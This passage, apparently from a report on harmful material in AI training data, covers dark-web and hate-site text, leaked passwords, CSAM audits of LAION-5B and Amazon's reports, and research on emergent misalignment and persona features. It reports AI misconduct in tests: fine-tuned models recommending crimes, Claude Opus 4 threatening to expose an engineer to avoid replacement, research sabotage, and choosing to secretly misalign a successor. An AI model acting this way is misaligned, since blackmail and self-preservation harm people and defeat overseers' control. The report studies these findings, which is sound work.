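| Method | Drug texts | Forum texts | Drugs to forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and grammar combined | 83.1 | 66.2 | 54.3 |
| XLNet | 85.0 | 65.3 | 48.2 |
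| BERT | 84.4 | 65.2 | 50.7 |
| BERT, retrained on the training texts | 83.8 | 71.0 | 51.7 |
| BERT, retrained on the training and test texts | 89.7 | 72.4 | 55.6 |

The language models did about as well as the simpler methods on the first two tasks. Each test set had only about 340 texts, so XLNet's lead of 1.9 points on drug texts amounts to six or seven answers. On the third task, the language models were no better than guessing, while KERMIT alone scored 58.4%. BERT was clearly ahead on drug texts only after the researchers retrained it to fill in missing words in the whole collection, including the test texts but not their labels. Retraining on the training texts alone didn't help with drugs, which suggests that much of the gain came from including the test texts.

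Ranaldi and colleagues conclude that language models owe some of their success on other tasks to having seen similar sentences in pretraining. They treat the Tor texts as new to the models because it was "extremely unlikely" that the training data included them, but they didn't check. For three of the four models, the assumption is irrelevant to web crawls because their training data didn't include any. BERT and ELECTRA learned from books and Wikipedia, and ERNIE from Wikipedia and a related database of facts. Only XLNet had web-crawl data, including 110 GB from Common Crawl, and it did no better than the others. That could mean that Common Crawl contains little dark-web text, but it could equally mean that the task was a poor test of familiarity.

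There are good reasons to doubt the task. Four people who tried to label 12 of the texts agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. One "illegal" text was a notice that all times are in UTC, and one "legal" text was a question about whether the customer had a coupon code. Sentences like these are common on the ordinary web, so at least some of the supposedly unseen text was probably familiar.

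A second sign comes from *DarkBERT* (Jin, Jang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a language model for cybersecurity research. The researchers wanted a large body of dark-web text and collected it from Tor themselves. They started with published lists of onion addresses, followed links from site to site and saved about 6.1 million pages. They then trained an existing model, RoBERTa, for about 15 more days on 5.83 GB of the text.

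Jin and colleagues' crawl of the dark web is only weak evidence that Common Crawl contained no Tor pages. They might have skipped the crawl if web-scale datasets had been an easy source of dark-web text, but they would have needed a concentrated collection even if Common Crawl had some Tor pages scattered through it.

DarkBERT's results are further evidence of how much dark web text differs from ordinary text. Jin and colleagues had the models sort Tor pages into topics such as drugs, gambling and hacking, and scored them with F1, a measure out of 100 that combines precision and recall. DarkBERT scored 94.3 on one collection, compared with 93.3 for RoBERTa and 92.1 for BERT, so an ordinary model could evidently recognise a page selling drugs without training on Tor pages. The difference was much larger when the models had to pick out ransomware groups' leak sites from similar pages. On unprocessed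 text, DarkBERT scored 80.0, BERT about 71 to 73 and RoBERTa 36, although the test used only 105 pages from leak sites. Training on dark web text seems to have helped with the more specialised material and made little difference to the rest.

### Extremist forums, passwords and personal records on the open web

A model can learn from people with bad intentions on the open web. thinc.blog's *Climate Denial, Hate Sites Used to Train AI. What Could Go Wrong?* (2023) quotes a Washington Post analysis from the same year, which ranked the roughly 15 million websites in C4 by how much text they contributed. The white supremacist site Stormfront was number 27,505, in the top 1%. Kiwi Farms, the harassment forum that also turned up in Dolma, was number 378,986. 4chan, an anonymous message board known for organising harassment campaigns, was much lower at 4,339,889, perhaps because C4's obscenity filter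 removed many of its pages.

The ranks establish that text from these three sites was in a filtered dataset, which no one has established for text from Tor. They don't show how many pages each site contributed or how many of those pages were hateful. An ordinary crawler could reach all three sites.

The open web also contains private information that was not stolen. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports that the company Truffle Security scanned Common Crawl's December 2024 archive and found about 12,000 API keys and passwords that still worked, or roughly one for every 220,000 pages. An API key is a secret code that lets one program use another company's service, often at the key owner's expense. Website developers had written these keys and passwords into their pages, so the finding is not evidence that stolen data from criminal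 forums had reached the archive.

The title overstates the evidence, because Truffle Security had no access to DeepSeek's own dataset. The company scanned the raw Common Crawl archive, and a developer who builds a training dataset from it may discard the page code where many such secrets are likely to be. Leon's finding shows that working passwords were available to anyone training on Common Crawl, but not how many a particular model was trained on.

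In the Washington Post's ranking of sites in C4, two of the 100 largest contained personal records. Coloradovoters.info, at number 40, and flvoters.com, at number 73, hosted private copies of state voter registration databases. Such records are public, and the people in them had only registered to vote. A filter for obscenity or hate isn't designed to remove their details, and blocking every Tor site wouldn't remove them either.

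## How much child abuse and grooming material has been found in training data?

Researchers and companies have confirmed several thousand items of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among the AI training images and videos they have checked. These items are a tiny share of collections containing billions of files, but each can be a record of a crime against a child, and the searches could find only part of what was there. There is much less evidence about text, such as the messages adults send to groom children, and it is mostly inference.

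### Counting images without looking at them

Most of the counts rely on hash matching. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, much like a fingerprint. Staff at a child protection organisation examine an image, confirm that it shows abuse and add its hash to a list. Other people can compare their files with the list without opening any pictures. In the United States, one such list belongs to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that Congress set up to receive reports of child exploitation. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review each file at least three times before adding the hash, and by the end of 2025 it was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

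A cryptographic hash changes completely if anything in the file changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash depends on how the picture looks, so two versions of one photograph get similar hashes even if one is smaller or more compressed. The searcher must choose how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. A looser setting finds more altered copies but flags more unrelated pictures. Neither kind of hash can identify an image that no organisation has catalogued.

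### The Stanford search of LAION-5B

Before 2023, people who worked with LAION-5B had seen worrying things in it, but nobody had measured the problem. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) was the first serious attempt to do so. David Thiel was then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the misuse of technology.

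LAION-5B holds about 5.8 billion links to images rather than the images themselves, so anyone who trains a model on it must first download them. Thiel couldn't lawfully download the images and look through them. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that he instead sent links to PhotoDNA, a perceptual hashing service run by Microsoft, which fetched each image and compared it with known abuse material. He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose staff were allowed to view them. They separated abuse images from false matches and from pictures in which they couldn't judge the person's age. Thiel also used cryptographic hashes from NCMEC and a classifier that could flag images missing from the lists of known material. The centre's staff also checked the classifier's strongest results.

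The search found more than 3,200 suspected items, according to paNOW's *‘Slap in the face’* (2023). Outside reviewers confirmed 1,008 of them. That is about 1 suspected item per 1.8 million links (5.8 billion ÷ 3,200) and about 1 confirmed item per 5.8 million.

Both rates are minimums for what the dataset once linked to. About 30% of the links that Thiel checked were already dead. If abuse images had disappeared at the same rate as everything else, there would originally have been about 1,440 for the 1,008 still live (1,008 ÷ 0.7). Thiel expected them to disappear faster, because hotlines work to have them taken down. He also checked only hundreds of thousands of images, a small part of the dataset, and hash lists leave out material that nobody has reported. His "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what he found.

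### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It complained that it had learned of the study from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although the Stanford team had known about the links for weeks or months. The complaint is fair because earlier notice would have let LAION act sooner.

LAION (2024) then ran its own check, using more than 16 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, plus others from Thiel. It compared them with hashes it had computed for the dataset's images in early 2023, so nobody had to open a link. It found 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Thiel's reviewers had confirmed. LAION called this a "strict upper bound" on the links to material its partners knew of, and said it refuted claims that there were many thousands.

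The second claim is too strong. LAION used cryptographic hashes, which miss any copy that a website has resized or compressed. This may be why LAION found only 1,714 links matching the 3,114 hashes Thiel supplied. The count also excludes material the partners didn't know about. LAION also argues that the number of accessible images is lower because more than half of the 2,236 links are probably dead. Dead links limit what someone can download today, but a model trained while a link still worked could have learned from the image.

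| Basis of the count | Items | Share of 5.8 billion links |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers' confirmations, 2023 | 1,008 | 1 in 5.8 million |
| LAION's matches, 2024 | 2,236 | 1 in 2.6 million |
| Thiel's suspected items, 2023 | over 3,200 | about 1 in 1.8 million |
| Five times Thiel's suspected items | about 16,000 | about 1 in 360,000 |

The last row applies Thiel's highest guess to his suspected items. Even then, CSAM would be far rarer in LAION-5B than toxic text is in C4 or FineWeb.

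On 30 August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. Thiel had worried that anyone could compare a corrected dataset with the old one and get a list of illegal images. To guard against this, LAION removed tens of millions of other links at the same time. It also removed 399 links supplied by Human Rights Watch, some of which led to private information about children but not to abuse.

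LAION conceded that the filters it had used when building the dataset weren't reliable enough, and recommended that other dataset builders get hash lists from child protection organisations. Thiel thinks using these lists would have kept out all known CSAM from the start.

The new version did not change models that developers had already trained on the old one. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular open-weight image generator, was one of them, and Thiel estimated that people had built thousands of other models from it. He recommended ending distribution of such models where feasible. By September 2024, the company Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the hosting site Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

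Thiel was cautious about how much the images had affected the models. In a passage of his study quoted in 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’*, he wrote that the material "likely does still exert influence", even though a model can combine concepts it has learned separately. He was more concerned that repeated copies of one picture could reinforce the image of a particular victim.

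### NudeNet

NudeNet, a much smaller dataset, had a far higher rate. It contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites, and researchers use it to train programs that detect nudity. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported nearly 680 images, about 1 in 1,000, that the centre knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful material of minors. More than 120 of them showed victims whom the centre described as identified or known.

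Most of the difference probably arises because NudeNet's builders deliberately collected nudity, while LAION-5B has pictures of all kinds. The Canadian centre's category is also somewhat broader than CSAM. But its count is another minimum, because the centre didn't search for material that was new to it.

The dataset had been available for download since June 2019, so the images had circulated among researchers for about six years. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the images themselves and 29 had used the classifier or model. Many of these researchers were presumably trying to keep harmful pictures off the internet, and it's unlikely they knew what they had downloaded. The download site has since removed the images the centre identified.

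### Amazon's million reports

In July 2025, the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had sent 380,000 of the 485,000. According to Techdirt, the article's headline was "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet".

Amazon's reports concerned possible matches with photographs and videos of real victims, not AI-generated images. Its software flagged them while scanning data the company had gathered to train its models. A Bloomberg investigation made this public on 29 January 2026, and The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* reprints it in full. Amazon said it had removed the flagged files before training. It also said that the data came from external sources and that it didn't have the details about their origin that investigators would need.

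The misreading began with the reporting form, which had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had studied the reporting system, explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies ticked it for an image that a model had produced, for a user's attempt to produce one, and for an old photograph found in training data. She notes that the mistaken version reached the press release for a Senate bill. The *New York Times* had published a correction a day after its article, but the correction described the total as generated material and attempts to create it, which still left out the scans of training data.

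By the end of 2025, the AI-related reports had reached 1.5 million. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes 1.1 million of them to Amazon. But NCMEC separately counted more than 182,000 reports of people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse imagery.

Amazon's number was also a very poor count of real abuse images. The company told Bloomberg it had used an "over-inclusive threshold" and expected many false positives. It later had people review the matches. In a letter of 22 April 2026 to Senator Chuck Grassley, who was investigating the reports, Amazon (2026) said that 4,376 of the 1,098,047 items were confirmed CSAM. The other 99.6% were false alarms, and Amazon retracted the reports.

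The original number was about 250 times too high. False alarms far outnumbered real cases, as with toxic text, but the effect is much more extreme here because CSAM is so rare. Amazon says only that it scanned "billions" of items. If that means 2 billion, its software wrongly flagged only about 1 item in 1,800, but confirmed CSAM was about 1 in 460,000, so nearly every alarm was false. If Amazon scanned 10 billion items, the confirmed rate would be about 1 in 2.3 million, close to the estimates for LAION-5B.

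A loose threshold works well for cleaning a dataset because it catches altered copies that a strict one would miss, and a developer with billions of files loses almost nothing by discarding a million innocent ones. But it is a bad way to decide what to report to an organisation that looks for children in danger. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* says that none of the 1.1 million reports was actionable, because none gave a location or a suspect. According to an update to Pfefferkorn's letter, the reports included neither the files nor their hashes. NCMEC therefore couldn't identify the false alarms, and it learned of them only in January 2026.

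Amazon has since changed how it reports. It gave NCMEC the web addresses of confirmed items where it had them, although it had said in January that it lacked the data for an actionable report. By August 2026, people were reviewing matches from the public web before Amazon reported them, and the reports included source addresses and file names, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon still publicly describes the source only as the public web. No one outside the company has confirmed that it removed everything it flagged, and its software searched only for known material.

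Other companies have found CSAM in training data too, but the numbers are hard to interpret. NCMEC counted more than 12,000 such reports in 2025 from companies other than Amazon. Two months earlier, Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting service, had described the other companies' reports to Bloomberg as "a handful". NCMEC hasn't explained the difference or published a false-alarm rate for the 12,000. At Amazon's rate, only about 48 would be real, but McNulty said the other companies' reports contained more useful detail, so they may well be more accurate.

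Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they had found and reported possible child sexual abuse material in training data. Meta said it searched for such material but wouldn't say whether it had found any. Anthropic said it also searched and had reported none from its training data. It's impossible to tell whether Anthropic's data were cleaner or its search missed more without knowing how each company searched.

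### Grooming messages and other text

The counts for LAION-5B, NudeNet and Amazon cover only images and videos. Hash matching works poorly on text, because changing one letter changes a cryptographic hash and people can easily reword a passage. A language model could classify the text instead, as in the audits of C4 and FineWeb. But a total for all toxic sexual pages doesn't show how many of them sexualise children.

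There is good evidence that such text exists online. NCMEC asks online services to remove what it calls predatory text, which covers sexually predatory comments and personal information about identified victims. In 2025, NCMEC sent more than 172,000 removal notices of all kinds, but it doesn't say how many concerned text or how many of the pages an ordinary crawler could have reached. Before Thiel's study, people had also pointed to captions in LAION-5B that seemed to describe illegal images. These captions are the most direct evidence about text because they are part of the training data, but Thiel described this evidence as anecdotal.

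Extending this evidence to language models takes some inference. A lot of grooming happens in private messages, which a web crawler can't read. But if a court or campaign group publishes an offender's chat logs on an open page, a crawler can save them. It can also save sexual fiction about minors from an open website. Filtering with a list of obscene words would probably remove some of the fiction, but it could easily miss a chat log in which an adult is trying to seem friendly. Some of this text has therefore likely reached web-scale datasets, but there is no sound basis for saying how much.

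Some of the text about grooming must also discuss it as a topic. NCMEC's public reports, for example, describe how offenders approach children so that parents and police can recognise the signs.

### How the law limits audits

Researchers can check a figure for hate speech by downloading the dataset and reading some of the pages, but doing the same for CSAM could be a crime. Thiel told Hendrix that people who used LAION-5B weren't legally allowed to search it for abuse images, and would have had to report any they came across. This is one reason the problem remained a rumour for so long.

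The law also makes disputes about the numbers hard to settle. LAION points out that no third party has rechecked the 1,008 confirmed items, but it understandably wouldn't open the links itself. Only a few organisations may view the material, and they have other work to do. Outsiders can't even run a hash search on the closed datasets behind most commercial models. Thiel suspected that these datasets had the same problem to varying degrees, and said he could study LAION-5B only because it was open.

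Merely holding a dataset can be legally risky. Thiel wrote that anyone who had downloaded the images in LAION-5B, even in late 2023, would have possessed thousands of illegal ones. But he told Hendrix that nobody was quite sure how the law applied to about a thousand such images among nearly 6 billion, since possession laws usually concern more intentional possession.

US federal law requires companies to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC once they become aware of it on their services, but they don't have to use NCMEC's hash list to look for it. They also don't have to say where they found the material, which is why Amazon could file a million reports containing almost no information. The duty to report doesn't give outside researchers permission to search a dataset.

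Britain has moved towards allowing some tests of whether AI models can produce CSAM. *Law change set to allow AI testing*, published by The Independent in November 2025, explained that developers couldn't lawfully check this because making CSAM was a crime, as was possessing it. The government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that month, and the bill became law on 29 April 2026. According to a UK government policy paper, the amendment lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Ministers said the testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

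A developer can't rely on the defence until the regulations are in place and it has an authorisation. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, wanted the law to make testing compulsory. The government wrote the clause mainly for testing what a model can generate, which doesn't require anyone to open its training data. Unless the regulations go further, a researcher inspecting a dataset may still have to work as Thiel did, with hashes and an organisation that is allowed to view the material.

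## How does harmful text change what a model does?

Harmful text can give a model facts people can misuse, passages it can repeat word for word, and concepts it can combine into something its training data didn't contain. It can also teach the model personas, which are characters or manners of speaking that the model can imitate and later adopt. Personas can spread bad behaviour to subjects the harmful text never mentioned.

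### Facts, copied passages and new combinations

A model stores a fact when the fact helps it predict text. If many pages mention the dose at which a common drug becomes dangerous, a model that stores the number will predict those pages more accurately. A hospital's guide to treating overdoses can supply that number as easily as a post encouraging suicide can, so removing only toxic pages would leave many dangerous facts in the data.

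Post-training can teach a model to withhold such facts, but not reliably. Mendu and colleagues show a safety-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen2 model suggesting methods of self-harm. Their single example doesn't show how often this happens or which pages the methods came from. In July 2026, Anthropic described a different approach, which puts knowledge with both helpful and dangerous uses into separate parts of a model that a developer can switch off.

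A model can also learn a passage well enough to repeat it exactly. Suppose a scam letter is 100 tokens long, and the model picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities. If it gives every correct token a probability of 0.8, its chance of producing the whole letter is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 5 billion. At 0.99 per token, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Training on 50 copies of the letter pushes the probabilities towards 0.99. Repeating a working password or somebody's home address does harm even if the passage has no other effect on the model.

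A model that can recite a text may not act on it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe training Claude at Anthropic on documents about how it should behave. They worried that it might memorise the documents without following them, but the versions that recalled the documents best also tended to behave best in tests. These documents were written to shape Claude's character, so the result doesn't show that a model able to recite a racist pamphlet will act like a racist.

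Harmful output is harder to trace when a model combines things it learned from different sources, because the training data contains no original. A language model that has learned how banks write to customers and how con artists create urgency can write a phishing email for a bank that opened last week. An image generator can learn about children from family photographs and about nudity from pornography, and may be able to produce an abuse image unlike anything in its training data. This is one reason it's hard to say how much the illegal images in LAION-5B affected Stable Diffusion.

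### Emergent misalignment

Learning personas helps a model predict text because what comes next depends on who is writing. A nurse and a bored teenager on a joke forum would reply differently to "My chest hurts, what should I do?" A model that can tell from the surrounding text which of them is writing will predict both replies better. Post-training then gets the model to answer as one character, a helpful assistant, but by then it has learned to imitate many others.

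In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on bad examples of one narrow task could change its behavior far beyond that task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment and extends it. A misaligned model acts against what its developers and users want, and Wang and colleagues apply the word to answers that show an intent to harm or control people, or that promote illegal or unethical acts.

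The effect was broad but far from constant. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Betley's team saw misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The second figure is probably the better guide to how often the model misbehaved. When Betley's team trained a model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. The difference is in what the code implies about its author, because an assistant who slips insecure code to an unsuspecting user lacks the good reason a teacher has for writing it.

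Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model on bad advice can cause misalignment, as training on insecure code can. They had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and then trained separate copies of the model on each set. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so the problem may be hard to catch by skimming a dataset.

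A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became broadly misaligned to a similar degree after fine-tuning, so the loss of safety training is unlikely to be the full explanation. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. They gave o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, high scores for wrong answers. A score carries much less information than a written example, so the model had probably learned most of the bad behaviour before this training. Its written reasoning sometimes named the persona it was adopting, such as a "bad boy".

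### The toxic persona feature

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues looked at its activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes each token. People can rarely interpret a single number in these lists, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second program that learns to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 2.1 million entries, called features, and the program could use only 64 of them for each token. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and researchers infer what it represents from the text that activates it most.

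Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the base model with text from its pretraining data, because they suspected that the important features formed during pretraining. They then ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after the bad fine-tuning, and picked out the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. A rise could have been a side effect, so they tested each feature by steering, which means adding its direction to the model's activations while the model writes:

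h′ = h + αd

Here h is the original list of activations, d is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the change. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. The researchers kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly with no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

They named the most powerful feature the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a "comically evil character", although nobody had trained that model on bad advice. Weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed their bad behaviour. The feature's average activation also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one.

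The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. When models were trained on a mixture of correct and subtly wrong health advice, misalignment showed up in the tests once 25% of the examples were wrong. With code, it took 75%. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% were wrong, while the models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

Different features produced different kinds of bad behaviour. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, whereas strengthening a satire feature did increase factual errors. Several of the top ten features related to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice. A model that recommends robbing a bank may therefore be imitating a villain or a comedian giving terrible advice as a joke, and the user can't necessarily tell which.

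In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models from three families. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. The effect was weaker in the other models, and in Qwen2.5 it was smaller than the effect of fine-tuning. As a check, the team also strengthened features chosen at random from those whose activation had risen, which almost never produced coherent misaligned answers.

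The best evidence that the fine-tuning draws on something already in the model comes from a blocking experiment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small group of directions in the model's activations that existed before any bad fine-tuning. When the researchers removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no bad training raised its misalignment rate to as much as 45.4%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict which questions it will later answer badly.

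Harmful fine-tuning may do more than switch a model from one persona to another. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers asked models to fill in questionnaires while playing a range of characters. After harmful fine-tuning, the characters became cruder and less distinct. This adds to the persona explanation without contradicting it, since a model could shift towards a villainous persona and also get worse at portraying other characters.

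### Which text activates the bad personas

Wang and colleagues searched an open collection of web text for the passages that most activated the toxic persona feature, and found mostly quotations from morally questionable characters. In collected chatbot conversations, the feature also activated strongly on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially when the user asked the model to play a character with no morals.

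Some of this text is not toxic in the sense used by Mendu and colleagues. One of the top passages for the toxic persona comes from a news report about an Australian award for sexist remarks, and the report quotes a slogan joking about rape. The top passages for sarcastic advice include a mock guide to running a hostile workplace and a satire about ignoring climate change, both of which criticise the behaviour they pretend to recommend. The model may have learned some of its harmful behaviour from text written to criticise such behaviour. A filter that removed toxic pages and kept topical ones would probably keep all three passages.

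For a more systematic look, Vetter and colleagues took a million web pages from the Common Crawl part of Dolma 3, spread evenly over 24 topics, and ranked them by how strongly they activated each of 23 features that could cause misalignment. The top pages were mainly blogs and opinion pieces on political or moral subjects, and descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites. Villains, domination and manipulation came up repeatedly, as did first-person accounts by victims of abuse. Few pornographic pages activated any given feature, but those that did activated it strongly.

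This is evidence about what the features respond to, not where they came from. Vetter and colleagues used Dolma as a stand-in for the four models' unpublished training data. Wang and colleagues likewise searched a different collection from the one they had used to train the autoencoder. To show that stories about villains created the features, someone would have to pretrain a model without those stories and see whether the features still appeared, which Vetter and colleagues couldn't afford to do.

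They did try a less demanding test, fine-tuning models on the pages themselves, but it mostly failed. The team first turned the pages into answers to suitable questions, leaving the human wording largely intact. The highest misalignment rate after this training was 4.6%, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. The team then had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Training on these raised the rate in Gemma 3 to 10.4%, with just under 10% of answers incoherent. The same procedure with randomly chosen pages gave 4.0%, so the subject of the pages mattered, but only when a model had used them to write new text.

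Wang and colleagues found a similar result with faulty human work, including insecure code from real projects and wrong answers to maths problems. These datasets barely activated the toxic persona feature, and less than 1% of answers were misaligned once the researchers excluded incoherent models. When GPT-4o lightly reworded some of the human text, the models trained on it were more coherent and less misaligned.

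Fine-tuning a model on people's mistakes and nasty writing doesn't seem to trigger emergent misalignment easily. That doesn't show that such text is harmless in pretraining, where a model reads billions of pages and first forms its personas. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant, so a small set of machine-written examples is enough to select it. This fits the steering results well, although nobody has yet established whether the question-and-answer format or the machine's phrasing selects the persona.

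### Text about hostile AI

Pretraining data also include much writing about AI, from film plots in which a computer turns on its crew to research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. If a model learns from some pages that AI systems resist shutdown, and from others that it is an AI system, it could combine the two and resist shutdown itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They tested it by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training text about AI.

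The first of four models was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove pages about AI and about menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with other web text. The other two models were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents. One model's documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described AI systems facing the same temptations and behaving well.

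The team then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, the model designs its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own. The added documents covered 2,671 of the situations, and the team held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would carry over to them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

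| Pretraining data | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected these models, but the evidence that hostile text makes a model hostile is weaker than the evidence that friendly text makes it friendly. Adding millions of documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate by only 6 points, to 51%, and had no effect on it in situations the documents didn't cover. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so 51% could mean the model had no settled preference. The drop from 45% to 31% is better evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment, though the blocklist also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI.

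Choosing between two printed options is also very different from carrying out a plan. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too small for realistic tests, and they had the resources for only one training run per dataset. They also tested whether friendly documents would protect a model against emergent misalignment, in which bad fine-tuning brings out another persona, and found that they did not.

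Anthropic has made a similar claim about its commercial models. In May 2025, Fortune reported on a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and learned from emails that another system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude often threatened to expose him. A year later, Anthropic said in a post on X that it believed the "original source" of the behaviour was internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*).

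Kutasov and colleagues' technical account, published at the same time, is more careful. They considered whether their own training had accidentally rewarded blackmail, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in that training. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with no examples of Claude using tools to act by itself, such as reading and sending a company's emails. They think that in the blackmail test, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted the way its pretraining data had led it to expect an AI character to act. They say these expectations "most likely" came from science fiction.

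The researchers have some evidence for this. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training were tied to the name. They also trained models on invented stories about admirable AI characters, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

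These experiments show that good stories help, but not that bad stories caused the problem, because a treatment can work even if its absence wasn't the cause. Anthropic hasn't reported training a version of Claude without science fiction, and Tice and colleagues' filtered model is the nearest thing to that test. Anthropic's public statement about the "original source" therefore goes further than its research supports. The explanation is also fairly comfortable for the company because it puts some of the blame on novelists, though Kutasov and colleagues openly say that the gap in safety training was Anthropic's own.

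### The HAVOC test of base models

Tice and colleagues could link behaviour to data because they trained models that differed only in their data. Without that comparison, a high rate of harmful output is hard to interpret. One example is HAVOC, a test that Mendu and colleagues built from the pages in their audit. They took 10,376 harmful and harmless snippets and cut each one where a harmful continuation seemed most likely. Six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families then continued the text for up to 200 tokens, and GPT-4o labelled the results.

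On average, 26.8% of the results were toxic. The rate was 9.6% when the opening was safe and 76.2% when it was toxic. These figures imply that about a quarter of the openings were toxic, so the average reflects which openings the researchers chose as well as how the models behaved.

The 76.2% probably also overstates how often the models wrote something harmful. For toxic openings, GPT-4o judged the opening and the continuation together. If a page began with a paragraph of racial abuse and the model added a harmless sentence about the weather, the whole text could still count as toxic because of the opening. The 9.6% doesn't have this problem, though it may include some of GPT-4o's false alarms.

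Even a perfect measurement wouldn't show that harmful pretraining data caused the harmful continuations, because for any base model, the most likely continuation of a hateful rant is more of the rant. Mendu and colleagues didn't test a model trained on clean data, leaving that comparison to future work. Without it, the similar rates across all six models can't show that training on cleaner data could help, as they suggest. A model trained on clean data might continue the rant less fluently, or it might pick up the tone and vocabulary from the opening and continue it just as fluently.

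HAVOC is still useful for showing that base models sometimes produce toxic text after a harmless opening and don't reliably avoid it after a toxic one. Few people use base models directly, however, so in practice it matters more how much of this behaviour remains after post-training.

### What post-training changes and what it leaves in place

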